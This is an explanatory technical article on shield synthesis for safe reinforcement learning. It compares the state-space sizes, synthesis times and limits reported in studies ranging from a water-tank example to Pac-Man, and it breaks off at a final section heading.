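# How large a state space can shield synthesis handle, and what stops it?

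## What does shield synthesis compute, and which state count is being quoted?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, called the reward. Over many attempts the agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much reward as possible. This method does not guarantee safety, because the agent has to try actions to learn their effects, and a penalty for accidents discourages them but does not rule them out.

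A shield is a component that lets the agent take only actions judged safe according to a model of the environment and a specification, which is a precise statement of what must never happen. Engineers compute the shield before learning begins. Roderick Bloem and colleagues proposed shields in 2015 for reactive systems, which are programs that respond continuously to inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to reinforcement learning.

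A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action, and both types rely on the same computation. A pre-shield removes the unsafe actions and lets the agent choose among the rest, so the learning algorithm must accept a list of forbidden actions. A post-shield checks the chosen action and replaces it with a safe one if necessary. This works with any learning algorithm, and even with a policy that is already trained, but Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) warn in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that overwriting actions can slow exploration and make it harder to link an action to its reward.

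That computation requires building a finite model of the environment and solving a game on it, so the method's usability depends on the model's size. Published sizes vary widely. Könighofer and colleagues say current methods can handle environments with billions of states, the worked example of Alshiekh and colleagues has 602, and a study of the arcade game Pac-Man mentions 10^50. Much of this variation comes from counting different things.

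### The computation, worked on a water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues explain the procedure using a 100-litre hot water tank. An agent opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to minimize the energy used for heating, which depends on the water level in a way that nobody knows beforehand. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second when the valve is open, and none when it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each new valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear.

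Synthesis starts with these requirements in a formal language. Linear temporal logic, a common choice, adds operators for time to ordinary logic: G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". The water limits become G(level > 0) and G(level < 100). The rule for closing the valve becomes

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

In words, if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it stays closed for the two steps after that. A second formula is the same with open and closed swapped.

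An algorithm then translates the formulas into a specification automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the run so far and enters an error state when the agent or the environment breaks the requirement. For the tank, the automaton can use six safe states to track the valve's position and how long ago it last changed. In two of them, the valve has been open or closed long enough to switch again. In the other four, it is one or two seconds into a new setting and must stay as it is. Checking the water limits requires no memory, since a single bad reading leads to the error state.

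The environment abstraction, a finite model separate from the automaton, describes how the water can behave. It keeps only what matters for safety and over-approximates the real tank, which means it must include everything the tank might do and may include more. Alshiekh and colleagues divide the tank into 100 levels of one litre each. From any level, an open valve can raise the water by 0 to 2 litres in a second, and a closed valve can lower it by up to 1 litre. The abstraction omits the heater because energy use cannot make the tank overflow. It also omits probabilities because it only has to include what could happen, however likely that is.

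The next step is to build the product game, a two-player game whose states pair a state of the abstraction with a state of the automaton. The agent plays against the environment, which chooses how much water flows each second. Pairing 100 levels with the 6 non-error automaton states gives 600 combinations. All combinations in which the automaton has reached its error state can be merged into one lost state. The cases in which the water did something the abstraction excludes can be merged into another state, where the agent wins because it only has to be safe in environments that match the model. The total is then 602. Without merging, the same construction would pair 7 automaton states with 101 abstraction states and give 707, so even in this toy example the count depends on whether states are merged.

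Solving the game means finding its winning region, the set of game states from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. The standard method works backwards from failure. It begins with the set of unsafe states. In each round it adds every state from which, for each action the agent might take, the environment has some response that leads into the set. When a round adds nothing, the algorithm has reached a fixpoint, and whatever lies outside the set is the winning region. Written from the safe side, with W₀ as the set of all safe game states, each round computes

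Wᵢ₊₁ = { g ∈ Wᵢ : some action a leads from g only to states in Wᵢ }.

Near the bottom of the tank, a state with 1 litre left and the valve closed for two seconds is lost in the first round, because the agent must keep the valve closed for a third second and the outflow may take the last litre. A state with 2 litres left and the valve closed for one second is lost in the second round, because the agent must wait two more seconds. With 3 litres left and the valve open and free to switch, closing it would lead to the lost state with 2 litres, but the agent can leave it open. The state therefore stays in the winning region, and only the action of closing is removed. At 4 litres closing is safe, because three seconds of outflow leave at least 1 litre and the agent can then open the valve again.

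The same reasoning applies at the upper end, where the flow is faster. Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow at up to 2 litres per second, so the level can rise by 6 litres if nothing flows out. Starting from 93 litres, the tank reaches at most 99 before the agent can close the valve, but starting from 94 it could reach 100 and overflow. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93. By this arithmetic, only nine combinations with a water level between 1 and 99 litres are ruled out, with three near the bottom and six near the top.

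The last step is to derive the shield from the winning region. In each state of the region, the shield allows exactly the actions whose possible outcomes all stay inside the region. This is the most permissive shield, meaning it blocks no action that is safe according to its model. Alshiekh and colleagues computed a post-shield for the tank in less than a second.

Könighofer and colleagues say the backward search runs in time linear in the size of the game graph, so doubling the number of states and transitions roughly doubles the running time. The search is therefore fast relative to the size of the graph, and problems begin when the graph is enormous.

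### Continuous systems and probabilities

The tank has whole-litre levels by design, but a system with continuous position and velocity has infinitely many states. Engineers divide such a state space into a grid, and the abstraction treats each cell of the grid as a single state. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this automatically and solves the same fixpoint equation as above, with cells in place of game states. Determining which cells an action can reach is undecidable for many of the systems the tool accepts, so the tool estimates them by simulating from sample points in every cell. Simulation can miss a rare transition, so Brorholt and colleagues test their shields statistically (no unsafe run in 10,000), whereas the tank example has a proof.

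Probabilities change the computation more deeply. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a model in which the agent picks an action and the next state is drawn from known probabilities. Replacing the probabilities with free choices by an opponent turns an MDP into a game of the kind solved for the tank. That worst-case view can block almost everything if each action carries some tiny risk. Probabilistic shields instead tolerate a small risk. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of action a in state s as

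risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a)(s′) · p(s′, h − 1),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, P(s, a)(s′) is the probability of reaching s′, and p(s′, h − 1) is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from s′ in the remaining steps. The horizon h is the number of future steps over which the shield computes the risk. The shield allows an action if its risk stays at or below a chosen threshold. A finite horizon is common because an event with a small chance at every step becomes almost certain in the long run. The work grows linearly with the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

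The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) blocks an action if its risk is too many times that of the safest available action. At least one action is therefore always allowed, even in a state where every choice is dangerous.

Neither test bounds the total risk of a run. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four steps and a limit of 10 percent. At each step the agent can choose a risky action, which causes an accident with probability 0.1, or a safe one, which never does. The shield allows the risky action every time, because the agent could choose the safe action from then on. An agent that takes the risky action four times has an accident with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, about 34 percent. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that a shield cannot, in general,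 both keep every policy under the threshold and leave every safe policy unchanged. The total probability depends on what the agent would do along all possible paths, and a shield observes only one of them. Shields that do guarantee the threshold may have to store the agent's earlier choices, so they may need more memory than the number of model states suggests.

### Six numbers under one name

Shield synthesis involves several objects, and a paper may report the size of any of them as "the state space". The table lists the six common counts with published examples.

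| Count | What it includes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full environment | Every feature, including rewards and collected items | About 10^50 states for a Pac-Man maze (Jansen and colleagues) |
| Safety-relevant model | Only the features that can affect safety | About 10^12 states for the same maze |
| Abstract cells | The boxes of a grid over a continuous space | 1,430,000 cells for a bouncing ball (Brorholt and colleagues) |
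| Product game | Pairs of abstraction state and automaton state | 602 states for the water tank (Alshiekh and colleagues) |
| Part actually built | The states that the tool generates and analyses | Many separate Pac-Man models of about 10^6 states each |
| Stored shield | The entries that the agent's computer keeps at run time | 2,972 regions for the bouncing ball |

The state count drops from 10^50 to 10^12 because the safety-relevant model leaves out the dots that Pac-Man eats. Each dot is either present or gone, so every additional dot doubles the number of states. Dots affect the score but cannot hurt Pac-Man. The safety-relevant model keeps only the position of Pac-Man, the position of each ghost and whose turn it is. With V positions and m ghosts, it has V^(m+1) · (m+1) states. Shield synthesis uses only this model, and the 10^50 figure is the size of the learning problem.

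Jansen and colleagues also avoided solving a model of 10^12 states in one piece. They looked 10 steps ahead and computed the shield separately for each decision, so each computation involved only the states reachable within those 10 steps. They also handled each ghost separately, combined the resulting probabilities, and ignored ghosts too far away to arrive in time. The largest maze took 269,426 separate checks. In a method like this, memory use depends on the size of one check, and running time depends on the number of checks multiplied by their size. Covering 10^12 states is a real achievement, but that figure is a poor guide to how much the computer had to hold in memory.

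The size of a stored shield also doesn't show how much work it took to synthesize. For the bouncing ball, Brorholt and colleagues first solved the game on all 1,430,000 cells. A second algorithm then merged neighbouring cells with the same allowed actions into 2,972 rectangular regions, which took a further 53 seconds. Merging helps the shield fit on a small embedded device, but it doesn't make synthesis easier, because synthesis has already finished. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a more extreme case. If the specification only forbids certain states, and the latest observation reveals the state of the abstraction, the shield needs no memory of the past. It then collapses to a single state, apart from the error state and the state won outright, even if the game was very large.

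### What the quoted times measure

The amount of computation synthesis needs depends on the number of states and transitions in the part of the game that the tool builds. For the tank, that part is the whole product game. For a grid with a simple "never enter this region" requirement, the count is close to the number of cells.

Even the right count can mislead, because states differ in how much they cost to build. Brorholt and colleagues report 218 seconds for the bouncing ball and 1,430 seconds for a boost converter, an electrical circuit that steps up a voltage. The converter has only 136,800 cells, about a tenth as many. Per cell, it took nearly 70 times as long. Most of the gap has a plain cause. The tool simulates each action from n sample points per dimension in every cell and repeats each simulation m times, so the number of simulations grows as

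cells × nᵏ × actions × m

for a system with k dimensions. The ball is nearly deterministic and needed m = 1. The converter's actions have widely varying outcomes, and the tool ran each simulation 20 times. That accounts for a factor of 20, and the rest must come from other differences between the two systems. One of them is that half of the ball's cells describe a ball that has already stopped, which makes them unsafe from the start. A third model, a random walk with 40,000 cells, also used m = 20 and took 82 seconds, about a fifth of the converter's time per cell.

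In that tool the simulations are part of synthesis, so the quoted time includes building the abstraction, but times quoted elsewhere may not. The algorithm of Alshiekh and colleagues takes a finished abstraction as its input, so "less than a second" excludes the work of devising one. Jansen and colleagues learned how the ghosts move in small training mazes before constructing any shield. Pranger and Könighofer treat modelling as a separate step that depends on the problem and can take considerable effort. Their tool reads a short description in PRISM, a language for probabilistic models, and computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training. It stores these risks, so a user can try several thresholds without repeating the computation, and a time quoted for one shield may cover many.

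The Pac-Man times are for a single processor core. The decisions are independent, so splitting them across several cores would reduce the times. Comparisons between the two early studies are fairer than most in one respect, because both used the same model of desktop processor with 16 gigabytes of memory.

### Three suspected limits and how to recognise them

The specification automaton, the resolution of the abstraction, or the solving of the game may limit how large a shield can grow. Each of these hypotheses would show up differently in reported data.

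Lengthening or tightening the requirement can enlarge the automaton even when the environment stays fixed. In the tank, a rule that each valve setting must last k seconds needs 2k safe automaton states. Three seconds give 6, and thirty would give 60 and a game of 6,002 states, with no change to the water. Because this growth is linear, a single timer is harmless, but independent timers multiply, so two valves with the three-second rule would need 36 combinations. The size of the game divided by the size of the abstraction measures how much the automaton adds. Where the specification only forbids certain states, that ratio is close to one, and the automaton cannot be what makes the game large.

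If resolution is the limit, synthesis should require more computation as the grid becomes finer, and coarser grids should fail. Halving the width of the cells in k dimensions multiplies their number by 2ᵏ, so doing this in two dimensions would take the bouncing ball from 1,430,000 cells to 5,720,000. The finer grid is needed only if coarser ones fail. Brorholt and colleagues observed this failure for the ball, where a coarser grid gave a less permissive shield or one in which no action counted as safe. Additional vehicles or robots also enlarge the abstraction, but in that case the state count jumps with each new agent while the grid resolution stays the same.

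Game solving is the hardest of the three to identify as the bottleneck. The backward search takes time linear in the size of the graph, so a computer that can build and store the graph should usually be able to solve it. Evidence that solving is the bottleneck would be a search that runs out of time even though the model is complete and memory remains, ideally with building and solving timed separately. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026), which synthesises shields that also limit the derivatives of a trajectory, provides some of this evidence. It reports time, peak memory and the share of states that the algorithm discards in each round. The experiments had a 60-second time limit but no memory limit, because no instance used too much memory within that time, so memory was not what stopped them. However, 60 seconds is short, and a single synthesis time does not separate building from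 solving.

If memory fails first instead, that would suggest the size of the model is the problem. Pranger and Könighofer expect this of their own tool. They say it handles only small state spaces because it lists every state explicitly, and they plan to switch to a symbolic representation, which describes whole sets of states at once.

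## How large were the first shielded learning examples?

The earliest experiments with shielded reinforcement learning were small. Alshiekh and colleagues tried their method on two grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari game Seaquest and the water tank, using a desktop computer with an Intel i7-4790K processor and 16 gigabytes of memory. The table shows the results from the 2017 version of their paper, which includes the size of the game only for the tank. The other sizes are estimates from the published rules.

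| Example | What the shield keeps track of | Size | Synthesis time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 grid with bombs | The robot's cell and its time on a bomb | At most 245 game states (estimate) | 2 s |
| 15×9 grid with a moving opponent | The cells of the robot and the opponent | About 1,000 to 6,000 game states (estimate) | 0.6 s |
| Car circling a block | Which sides of the car are near a wall | At most 256 sensor readings (estimate) | 2 s |
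| Seaquest | Depth, oxygen and divers on board | Not reported | Not reported |
| Water tank | Water level and valve timer | 602 game states | Under 1 s |

The version that Alshiekh and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2018 has no bombs in the smaller grid. It also replaces Seaquest with an 18×5 maze modelled on Pac-Man, and synthesizing the shield for that maze took less than 7 seconds.

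### Two grid worlds

In both grids a robot moves north, south, east or west and has to visit coloured regions in a fixed order. The 9×9 grid contains walls and four bombs. The robot must not hit a wall, and it must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. The 15×9 grid has no bombs, but an opponent circles the centre, and the robot must not crash into it or into a wall. The shield ignores which regions the robot has already visited, because that affects only the reward.

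The sizes of the two games follow from these rules. Checking the crash rule requires no memory, because the robot breaks it by moving in a direction where there is an obstacle, so its automaton has one safe state. Checking the bomb rule requires counting steps, and its automaton has three safe states. The robot has at most 81 positions on the 9×9 grid, which gives 81 × 3 = 243 combinations of position and automaton state, plus the lost state and the state won outright. The actual number is lower because walls occupy some of the cells and the step count matters only on the four bombs.

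For the larger grid, the abstraction has to include the opponent's position as well as the robot's. The robot has at most 135 positions. If the opponent follows a fixed loop, it has between 8 positions (the shortest loop, around the central cell) and 44 (the longest, along the border), which gives between 1,080 and 5,940 combinations. If the opponent could be on any cell, there would be 135² = 18,225.

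By this estimate, the smaller grid also had the smaller game, yet its shield took more than three times as long to compute. Alshiekh and colleagues do not explain the difference. The bomb rule is the obvious candidate, because the 9×9 grid had two requirements and the 15×9 grid had only one. But the second requirement only triples the number of combinations, which leaves the 9×9 game far smaller than the 15×9 game. If the bomb rule caused the delay, it was probably because translating and combining the requirements took longer, rather than because of the number of states.

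Much of the 2 seconds may also have gone into work that does not depend on the size of the game, such as starting the program. Two seconds for 245 states is about 8 milliseconds per state, while the bouncing ball described earlier took about 0.15 milliseconds per cell, including the simulations. The tools and computers differ, but a gap of more than fifty times suggests a large fixed overhead. The 2018 version doesn't settle this because it reports only that each grid took less than 2 seconds.

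The 9×9 game is also very easy to solve. Walls do not move, so a robot that has just entered a cell can always go back the way it came. A robot that has used up its time on a bomb can step off it. The robot can therefore stay safe from any safe state, and the backward search should stop after one round without removing anything. In the larger grid, the search may have states to remove, because the opponent could block the robot's only way out of a dead end.

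The shields worked in both grids, where only the unshielded agents received negative rewards. In the larger grid, the agent found the best route in only one setting. In that setting, it submitted its three preferred actions in order, the shield took the first safe one, and the agent received no penalty for the rejected actions.

### What the car's shield leaves out

The car example has a much larger environment. An agent learns to drive clockwise around a block in an arena of 480×480 pixels without hitting a wall. In each step the car moves 3 pixels and can turn by up to 7.5 degrees. Turns of 7.5 degrees give 48 possible headings, so counting only whole-pixel positions, the car has

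480 × 480 × 48 = 11,059,200

configurations. Its real position can also fall between pixels, so even this number is a simplification.

The shield receives almost none of this information. In the 2018 version, the car has eight sensors spaced evenly around it, and each one triggers when a wall is less than 60 pixels away. Together they can give at most 2⁸ = 256 different readings, which is 1/43,200 of the number of configurations. The game may have more than 256 states, because the abstraction may need extra ones to describe how readings follow one another. Synthesis took 2 seconds.

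Such a crude model can work because the car turns tightly compared with the distance at which the sensors trigger. A car driving straight at a wall from 60 pixels away would hit it after 20 steps. If it starts turning immediately, it is parallel to the wall after 12 steps and has come roughly 23 pixels closer. This leaves enough room that the shield does not need the car's exact position or heading.

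A shield built from a crude model may block safe actions. The sensors give the same reading whether the wall is 10 pixels away or 50, so a shield that relies on the current reading has to treat both cases alike and may force the car to turn away when it still has plenty of room. Even so, the shielded agent learned faster than the unshielded one and never crashed, while the unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training.

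A faster car, or one with a wider turning circle, would need an earlier warning. In a narrow street, that warning might always be on, so the model would have to include actual distances and headings. The small model therefore depends on this particular car and track, and someone had to recognise that it was sufficient.

### Seaquest and the choice of what counts as safe

In Seaquest, the agent controls a submarine that picks up divers, avoids or destroys objects, and has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The agent receives only images of the screen, but the shield uses three quantities that Alshiekh and colleagues compute from the game simulator's internal state: the submarine's depth, its remaining oxygen and the number of divers it has collected.

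These values are enough for the two rules the shield enforces. The submarine must surface before the oxygen runs out, and it must not surface while it has enough oxygen but no divers. Neither rule depends on the position of anything else on the screen, so the model can omit those positions. Reading the values from the simulator also avoids having to recognise them in an image, which a shield for a real submarine would have to do.

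The choice of rules matters as much as the choice of model. Neither of the Seaquest shield's two rules concerns collisions, although avoiding objects is a large part of the game. A shield against collisions would need to track the positions and movements of nearby objects, and each additional object would multiply the number of states. The Seaquest shield prevented every violation of its rules and left the agent's score about the same, but this result is little evidence of how hard it would be to keep the submarine safe overall.

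All of these shields took little computation to synthesize because a person had already found a small safety-relevant model. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for such a model the main downside of their approach, and argue that it is unavoidable and worth the effort. Their experiments support the claim that abstraction can make synthesis easy. But no example grows until the computer runs out of time or memory, so the experiments don't show how far synthesis can go.

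### Learning the model instead

*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga et al., 2022) describes a later experiment in which a program learns the model while the agent trains, instead of starting with a hand-made one. The program records the agent's actions and what follows them, merges situations that appear to behave alike, and repeatedly rebuilds the shield from the resulting model.

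One of their tests uses a modified version of the car. The shield's input consists of the car's position in a grid of 60×60-pixel cells, its heading in one of eight ranges, and whether it hit a wall in the previous step. That gives at most 64 × 8 × 2 = 1,024 inputs. Shielding added 153.7 minutes to the training time on average, compared with 2 seconds for the shield built from a hand-made model. These times aren't directly comparable, because the 153.7 minutes include learning the model and rebuilding the shield throughout 200,000 training steps, while the 2 seconds exclude the work of making the model by hand.

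The learned shield also gives a weaker guarantee than a shield with a correct hand-made model, which is safe from the first step. Waga and colleagues prove that the learned shield is safe once its model covers everything the real system can do. Until then, it treats actions with unknown results as safe, because otherwise the agent could never explore, so some accidents must happen before the shield can prevent similar ones. In a 5×5 grid with two robots, the average number of training episodes with a violation fell only from about 6,996 to 5,623.

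Even with this method, people must decide what the shield observes. In a car-racing game, the learning agent receives colour images of 96×96 pixels. The shield receives only whether the car is on the road, on the grass or outside the arena, and whether the road ahead is straight, curves left or curves right, which makes nine combinations. Shielding added about 81 minutes to training in this game and about 70 minutes for the water tank, so the much richer images made little difference to the added time.

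### Drone deliveries in 2025

Könighofer and colleagues again used grid worlds for their two demonstrations in *Communications of the ACM*, in which an agent flies a delivery drone. In one, a second drone shares the grid, and they assume it is trying to cause a collision. The shielded agent never collided and learned to deliver packages in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent took. The unshielded agent eventually reached a similar reward, after many collisions.

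In the other demonstration, the danger comes from wind. Each cell has a wind direction, and the wind has a 5 percent chance of pushing the drone that way. The shield calculates the risk of hitting a building within the next 20 steps and blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold of 0, 3 or 5 percent. With a threshold of 0, the drone learned to fly all the way around the buildings, which lowered its final reward. With the other two thresholds, it flew between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls than the unshielded drone. Drones trained with these two thresholds learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded drone and the one with a threshold of 0.

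The article gives no state counts or synthesis times for either demonstration, and the README for the published code, isec-tugraz's *CACM Shielding Demonstrations*, gives no model sizes either. The sizes can still be estimated from the rules of each demonstration. On a grid with n free cells, the wind model needs about n states, because the wind direction is fixed for each cell. The model with two drones needs up to 2n² states, to cover both positions and whose turn it is. An open 20×20 grid, for example, would give about 400 states for the wind model and up to 320,000 for the two-drone model. With four actions and a horizon of 20, the wind shield would then require 400 × 4 × 20 = 32,000 risk calculations.

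The size of these models also depends on which features people chose to leave out. Könighofer and colleagues give the temperature and the drone's destination as examples. If the destination could be any free cell, including it would multiply the number of states by the number of free cells, n. The two-drone example would grow from 320,000 states to 128 million.

Unlike the 2017 experiments, the demonstrations include probabilities and adjustable risk. They are meant to show how shields affect learning, and they don't test how large a model their software, Tempest, can handle. Pranger and Könighofer describe Tempest as limited to small state spaces.

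Pranger and Könighofer have since automated the modelling step for one family of environments. Their library MiniGridSafe translates its grid worlds, which have slippery tiles and other moving agents, into formal models. This is possible because these environments already consist of cells and simple movement rules. For anything else, the user still has to write the model and a function that converts each observation into one of the model's states, and decide which features to drop and how coarsely to divide continuous values. They plan to add automatic translations for Isaac Lab, a robotics library, and PettingZoo, a collection of environments with several agents.

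## How large are the models behind the arcade-game shields?

The largest state counts in the shielding literature come from arcade games. In 2025, Könighofer and colleagues wrote that shielding can handle environments with billions of states, citing only *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020), the conference version of the Pac-Man study. They added that real-world applications may need methods that scale much further.

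The state counts in the Pac-Man study are about 10^50 for the full game, 10^12 for the safety-relevant model and 10^6 for each model that the computer checked. The 2025 figure of a billion (10^9) matches none of these. It is a thousand times smaller than the count for the safety-relevant model and a thousand times larger than the count for each checked model.

### Where the counts come from

For a maze with V free tiles and m ghosts, the formula given earlier puts the size of the safety-relevant model at

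V^(m+1) · (m + 1)

states. The smallest maze in the study is a grid of 9×7 cells with one ghost. It has at most 63 free tiles, so its model has at most 63² × 2 = 7,938 states. The true number is lower because walls occupy some of the cells.

Jansen and colleagues give a figure of 10^12 states for the classic Pac-Man maze. If this is their largest maze, which has 27×25 cells and four ghosts, the formula implies about 182 free tiles, or roughly a quarter of the grid. The full game has 10^50 states, which is 10^38, or about 2^126, times as many. Each dot doubles the count, so the maze must have roughly 126 dots.

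The formula gives at most 3.3 billion safety-relevant states for a maze of 17×10 cells with three ghosts, which could be where a count in the billions comes from. The study includes such a maze, but the shield performed poorly in it.

### How the checks stay small

Jansen and colleagues never built the model with 10^12 states, because it would fill a terabyte even at one byte per state and their computer had 16 gigabytes of memory. They describe five ways of reducing the work, some of which lose information.

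The 10-step horizon keeps the model smaller by excluding every position that the characters cannot reach within 10 steps. It also limits how far errors in the learned model of the ghosts can add up, and it avoids the near-certainty of an accident over unlimited time. But the shield cannot account for any danger more than 10 steps ahead.

Building a separate model for each decision loses nothing. The shield never blocks the safest action, so, as Jansen and colleagues prove, the lowest achievable risk in each state is the same with and without the shield. The program can therefore compute what to block in one position without knowing what it will block elsewhere.

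These two measures aren't enough when there are several ghosts. Suppose each character can reach 30 tiles within the horizon. Pac-Man and four ghosts then produce up to 30⁵ × 5 = 121.5 million states for a single decision, compared with 30² × 2 = 1,800 for Pac-Man and one ghost.

Jansen and colleagues identify the number of agents as the main cause of this explosion, which is why they handle each ghost separately. They combine the resulting risks using the inclusion-exclusion principle from probability theory. If two ghosts would catch Pac-Man with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the combined risk is

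p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂,

which is correct if the two events are independent. According to Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, the computation before learning covered only one ghost, and the program combined the results for several ghosts during play.

Treating the ghosts separately also reduces the number of checks. With 182 free tiles, Pac-Man and one ghost can occupy 182² = 33,124 combinations of positions, while Pac-Man and four ghosts can occupy about 2 × 10^11. If each direction Pac-Man can take needs its own check, one ghost requires around 100,000 checks. The largest maze took 269,426, which is the same order of magnitude and far below 10^11. The shield can respond in any of the 10^12 states by combining results computed for each ghost separately.

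Two characters that each move ten tiles cannot meet if they start more than 20 tiles apart, so leaving out a ghost that far away does not change the risk within the horizon. This helps most in large mazes, where many pairs of positions are far apart.

The last measure is to shield only the most dangerous positions. Jansen and colleagues tested this in a simulated warehouse, where forklift trucks collect packages from shelves and take them to a shared exit. Some corridors may be too narrow for two trucks to pass. The shield controls one truck, and only at the crossings closest to the exit, where traffic is heaviest.

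| Crossings with a shield | Average score | Runs with all packages delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −186 | 16% |
| 2 | −27.6 | 31% |
| 4 | 303 | 59% |
| 8 | 420 | 71% |

Shielding more than eight crossings made very little difference. A run ends when the truck has delivered every package or collided with another truck, so 29 percent of runs with eight shielded crossings still ended in a collision. The study gives no state counts or synthesis times for the warehouse, so it shows that a partial shield can be useful but not how much computation it saves.

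### What the six hours consisted of

The table below gives the results for all four Pac-Man mazes. The state counts come from the formula and assume no walls, so they are upper limits. A check is one call to Storm, the program that calculates the probabilities. The times are for a single processor core.

| Maze | Ghosts | States, at most | Checks | Total time | Time per check | Win rate without shield | Win rate with shield |
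|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7 | 1 | 7,938 | 5,912 | 584 s | 0.099 s | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| 17×6 | 2 | 3.2 million | 5,841 | 1,072 s | 0.184 s | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 17×10 | 3 | 3.3 billion | 51,732 | 3,681 s | 0.071 s | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 27×25 | 4 | 7 × 10^14 | 269,426 | 19,941 s | 0.074 s | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Total time increased mainly because the number of checks did. From the smallest maze to the largest, the number of checks grew 46-fold and the total time 34-fold, while the time per check fell by a quarter. The 17×6 maze is an exception. It needed slightly fewer checks than the 9×7 maze but took almost twice as long, and Jansen and colleagues don't explain why.

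Splitting up the work probably slowed the calculation for the smallest maze. The whole model has at most 7,938 states, and a single backward calculation over 10 steps would give the risk of every action in every state. With four actions per state, this takes at most 7,938 × 4 × 10 = 317,520 small calculations, which a desktop computer can do in well under a second. The program made 5,912 separate checks and took almost ten minutes. Most of that time must have gone into starting the checks and rebuilding parts of the model that many of them share. The piecewise method makes sense for the large mazes, where the complete model would not fit in memory. Jansen and colleagues report that memory was not a problem even in the largest maze.

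The reported size of about 10^6 states per model is hard to reconcile with these times. Building a new model of that size for each 0.074-second check would require generating more than 13 million states per second. The tool that computed the bouncing-ball shield processed about 6,600 cells per second, although it also had to run simulations. A complete model of the largest maze with only one ghost has at most 675² × 2 = 911,250 states. The 10^6 figure may therefore describe the largest models, or a complete one-ghost model, and most checks probably covered far fewer states.

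This suggests that the available hardware could still handle the largest maze. Using all four cores would have cut the time to about 83 minutes. A larger maze would have taken longer but would not have needed much more memory. The experiment instead stopped being useful because Pac-Man no longer won.

### Why Pac-Man still loses to four ghosts

Pac-Man wins if he collects every dot before a ghost catches him. The shield raised the win rate from 4 to 84 percent with one ghost, but only from 1 to 7 percent with three. With four ghosts, the win rate was zero with or without the shield.

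In the largest maze, the shield helped Pac-Man survive longer and raised the average score from −129 to 340. Pac-Man earns 10 points for each dot, loses 1 point per step and loses 500 points when a ghost catches him. Collecting a dot takes at least one step, so an average score of 340 in games that all end in capture means that he collected at least 93 dots per game on average, compared with at least 41 without a shield.

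Jansen and colleagues attribute the poor win rates to the shield's ten-step horizon, which they say is too short to keep three or four ghosts from encircling Pac-Man before he finishes the game.

The separate treatment of the ghosts is another possible explanation, which they don't discuss. A constructed example, not from their study, shows how this approach can fail. A straight corridor has seven tiles and an exit at each end. Pac-Man is on tile 4, one ghost is on tile 1 and another is on tile 7. Both ghosts always move towards him.

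If only one of the two ghosts existed, Pac-Man could leave through the exit on the other side and stay ahead of it, so the minimum risk from each ghost alone is 0. The formula combines these values into 0 + 0 − 0 × 0 = 0. With both ghosts present, however, both exits are blocked and a ghost catches Pac-Man by the third round, so the true risk is 1.

Both directions appear risk-free, so the shield allows both. For the same reason, it would have let Pac-Man enter the corridor while the ghosts were closing in. A longer horizon would not correct this error, because three rounds with three characters make nine moves, which already fit within the 10-step horizon.

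The separate calculation cannot overstate the minimum risk in this model, because each ghost's move depends only on its own position and Pac-Man's. Let q₁ and q₂ be the highest achievable probabilities of avoiding each ghost when it is alone. To avoid both, Pac-Man must choose a single action that works against both ghosts, whereas the separate calculations may assume a different action for each. Applying this argument at every step, backwards from the horizon, shows that the probability of avoiding both ghosts is at most q₁q₂. The true minimum risk is therefore at least 1 − q₁q₂, which is the value the inclusion-exclusion formula gives when p₁ = 1 − q₁ and p₂ = 1 − q₂. This lower bound can be 0 even when the true minimum risk is 1.

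The short horizon and the separate calculation for each ghost could each explain why the win rate falls as the number of ghosts rises. A longer horizon would help Pac-Man avoid dead ends where one ghost could trap him, but it would not reveal an encirclement, because each calculation includes only one ghost. The published results don't show which problem matters more, because the horizon was always 10 and the mazes with more ghosts were also larger.

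Jansen and colleagues could have run a direct test in the 17×6 maze by computing one shield from the joint model and another from separate models, then comparing the win rates. With two ghosts, the joint model has at most 3.2 million states, only about three times the size they report for their checks.

Other parts of the experiment may also have contributed to the losses. The program temporarily loosened the shield whenever Pac-Man stopped making progress. The learning agent was very simple, and its only inputs were the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision was imminent, and whether a ghost was one step away. The win rates cover 300 games during training, so they include games from before the agent had learned much.

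Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) note in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the Pac-Man method gives no formal guarantee for the agent's policy and may violate safety in practice. Their own shield limits the total risk of a run. The agent starts with a risk budget and divides it among the possible next states, and no state may receive less than the shield's estimate of the lowest risk achievable from there. The proof requires that these estimates are never too low. The Pac-Man method's combined values for several ghosts are lower bounds, so they could not support such a guarantee.

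### Computing the shield during play

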